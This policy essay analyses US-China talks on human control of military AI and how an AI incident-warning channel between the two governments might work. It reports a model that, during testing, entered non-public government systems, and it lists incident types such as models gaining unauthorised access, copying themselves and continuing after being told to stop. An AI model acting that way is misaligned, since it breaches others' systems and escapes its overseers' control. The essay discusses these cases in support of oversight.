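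Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, which she also reported, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". BigGo Finance adds that the presidents discussed superintelligence but not what the word meant.

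Bessent was more specific a day later, telling the American television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

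If China confirmed the understanding, it would go well beyond the one reached in Lima, covering the use of force in general rather than one decision about nuclear weapons. But Bessent described two different rules. A ban on leaving "any" military decision to a machine would cover the automatic guns that warships use to shoot down missiles arriving too fast for a sailor to react. If the rule applied only to "major" actions, those guns would be allowed, and each government could decide what counts as major. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

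Although the Lima statement covers much less, it is still the stronger of the two because both governments wrote it down in nearly the same words. The evidence for Shenzhen is a general phrase from China about human control and a finance minister's recollection of what two presidents said about war.

### Did the November session take place?

It isn't clear whether the planned talks on AI took place. In September, Bessent expected senior officials to meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and how to communicate during an incident, according to the Hong Kong business site now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that, as of 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit opened, the governments had still not announced a date.

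The presidents' own conversation may have been the session. The Korea Times had suggested this in September, when it interpreted the White House's promise of another exchange "by November" as a reference to Shenzhen. In that case, the session took place and produced a general commitment to guardrails or human control.

If the governments meant a working meeting of officials, there was no public sign of one by early December. Bessent counted the understanding on military AI among the trip's major achievements. In the Reuters report, he did not mention an exchange of testing methods or a working alert line, the results he had predicted ten days earlier. Officials may have met quietly, as they often do before summits. But governments that hold a dialogue to become more transparent to each other should at least tell the public when it has happened.

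The presidents have another chance soon, since they are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### How an incident channel would work

A warning from one country to the other would have to go through five steps:

1. A developer notices that one of its models has done something dangerous.
2. The developer tells its own government.
3. Officials decide that the event is serious enough to report.
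4. They send the other government a warning.
5. The other government checks the warning, acts on it and replies.

Trump and Xi have agreed on the fourth step. Bessent has said the warning should be swift, but neither government has published the rest of the design. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes found the same gaps in November.

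| Question | What the governments have made public | Who has to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | An American proposal to cover national security events | Scientists can describe types of event, governments choose the threshold |
| Who staffs the line? | Nothing | Governments |
| What must a warning contain? | Nothing | Scientists can design a form, governments decide what stays secret |
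| What happens after a warning? | Nothing | Governments, with technical advice on containment |

An Australian case shows why it is hard to define a national security event. In June 2026, while OpenAI was training and testing a model, the model got into non-public parts of a government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any individual's records, according to EconoTimes. If the service had been Chinese, the incident might not have qualified as a national security event that called for a US warning, because nobody was hurt and the data were not very sensitive. But a safety researcher would still want to know that a model had left a test and entered a foreign government's computers.

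Bessent's own descriptions do not quite match either. In September he spoke of runaway agents and non-state actors, including those who operate in cyberspace. In November he spoke of a serious incident involving a country's own models. Suppose a criminal group in a third country downloads a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to attack an American hospital. The group is a non-state actor and the model is Chinese, but the developer and the Chinese government may not know about the attack until the Americans tell them.

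Scientists could help by defining incidents as observable events, such as a model gaining access its operators had not given it, copying itself to another computer, continuing after being told to stop, or reaching systems in another country. Officials could then decide which combinations of these events require a call. That decision would still be political, because a low threshold produces false alarms and embarrassing reports, while a high one may delay the first warning until it is too late.

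The contents of a warning matter just as much. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. For example, if an American AI agent got into the control system of a Chinese power grid, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American computers. An American official could call to say it was an accident, but an official would say the same about a deliberate attack.

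The warning would be more believable if it included facts that the Chinese engineers could check for themselves, such as which computers the agent was using, when it got in and how to shut it out. Specialists from both countries could agree on a standard form in advance. The form would have to be short to limit what it reveals. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even these.

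Only the two governments can decide who answers a hotline between them. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A hotline between trade negotiators might be less sensitive than one between generals, but trade negotiators don't usually work at night. The governments also have to make sure they hear about incidents. Bessent has said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and that the laboratories were free to slow down. He has a point, but a company that expects blame has a reason not to report incidents.

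The Cold War gives some grounds for patience. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. On the same timetable, it would be 2034 before the United States and China settled which AI incidents to report. They could go faster by practising, with officials sending each other warnings about hypothetical incidents to find out where the procedure fails. The Group of Scientific Experts likewise tested its seismic network on ordinary earthquakes long before there was a treaty.

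### Track 2 and the nuclear statement

The case that private experts helped prepare for these talks depends largely on a Track 2 dialogue about AI and national security run by Brookings and Tsinghua University's CISS. It began in October 2019 and has continued under three American presidencies, including the 28 months when officials were not meeting about AI. John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, led the two sides.

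In December 2020 Allen and Fu described the discussions in *Together, the U.S. and China Can Reduce the Risks From AI*, an essay in Noema magazine. The participants had considered which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons and how people should supervise such weapons. The group later worked on a shared glossary of AI terms, the kind of preparation an incident channel needs.

Like this work, the Lima statement holds that a human should stay in charge. But Biden and Xi only made a promise about how each country would control its own nuclear weapons. They did not agree to a list of forbidden targets, which would restrict what each country could do to the other and is a much harder promise to make. If the governments drew on the private discussion at all, they adopted its least demanding part.

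In Brookings' *From Geneva*, a podcast episode from the summer of 2026, participants Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman drew on seven years of the dialogue to argue that sustained contact matters despite the rivalry. This is a more modest claim than authorship of the Lima statement. They also discussed the prospects for new official talks and both countries' concern about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats. Both men worked in the White House under President Barack Obama, so they know how officials use outside advice, but they also have an interest in their own project's reputation.

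The resemblance has at least three possible explanations. The experts may have persuaded the officials. The officials may have used the experts to test an idea they already favoured, which would have been easy because the experts included former diplomats and a retired general. Or both groups may have got the idea from somewhere else, since it is fairly obvious that a human should decide whether to start a nuclear war. The American policy of 2022 is consistent with any of these explanations.

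Better evidence would concern the Chinese side, because that is where the position changed:

- a Chinese official document from before Lima that cites the dialogue or one of its papers;
- unusual wording that appears first in the experts' drafts and then in the official text;
- an official who attended or received a briefing, and who argued for the pledge afterwards but not before.

The uranium deal of the 1990s meets this standard, but nobody has shown anything similar for Lima. This doesn't prove the dialogue had no influence, because private talks such as Pugwash leave few records and the Chinese documents may stay closed for decades.

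It is also unclear whether private talks helped bring about the official Geneva meeting of 2024. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese specialists, some of them from Tsinghua, in Geneva in July and October 2023. American officials knew about those meetings, so the private talks may have made the official ones easier to arrange. But Biden and Xi had their own reasons for putting AI on the agenda in California in November 2023. The official talks followed the private ones by a few months, which is weak evidence that the private ones led to them.

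Success here may also lend little support to the claim that *scientists* should lead, because most of the best-known people in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue are former officials, officers and scholars of international relations. Their advantage is knowing what a government can accept. If they did bring about the Lima statement, the credit belongs to informal diplomacy more than to researchers who agree on the evidence.

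### Where the incident channel came from

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in can't have been the reason for that agreement. The break-in probably did affect the incident channel, since Bessent discussed it in the same television interview in which he explained what the hotline was for.

The UN panel's brief on the break-in is a less likely source, because it came out a day after Bessent put his proposal to He Lifeng. Officials may have seen a draft, and the scientists in Venice had asked for incident reporting two years earlier. On the public evidence, though, an accident and an approaching summit did more to produce the channel than any scientific text.

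Experts have since turned to the details, and in October Brookings held a discussion of practical steps for the new dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The governments acted first and specialists are now trying to work out what they agreed to, which is the reverse of the order that supporters of scientific exchange usually describe. This order may also give experts a better opportunity to have influence. In 2024 the presidents needed no technical help to say that people should control nuclear weapons, but the governments can't run an incident channel without a definition of an incident. If the definition they eventually adopt closely follows a draft that American and Chinese experts had already published, the experts' influence will be much easier to establish than it was at Lima.
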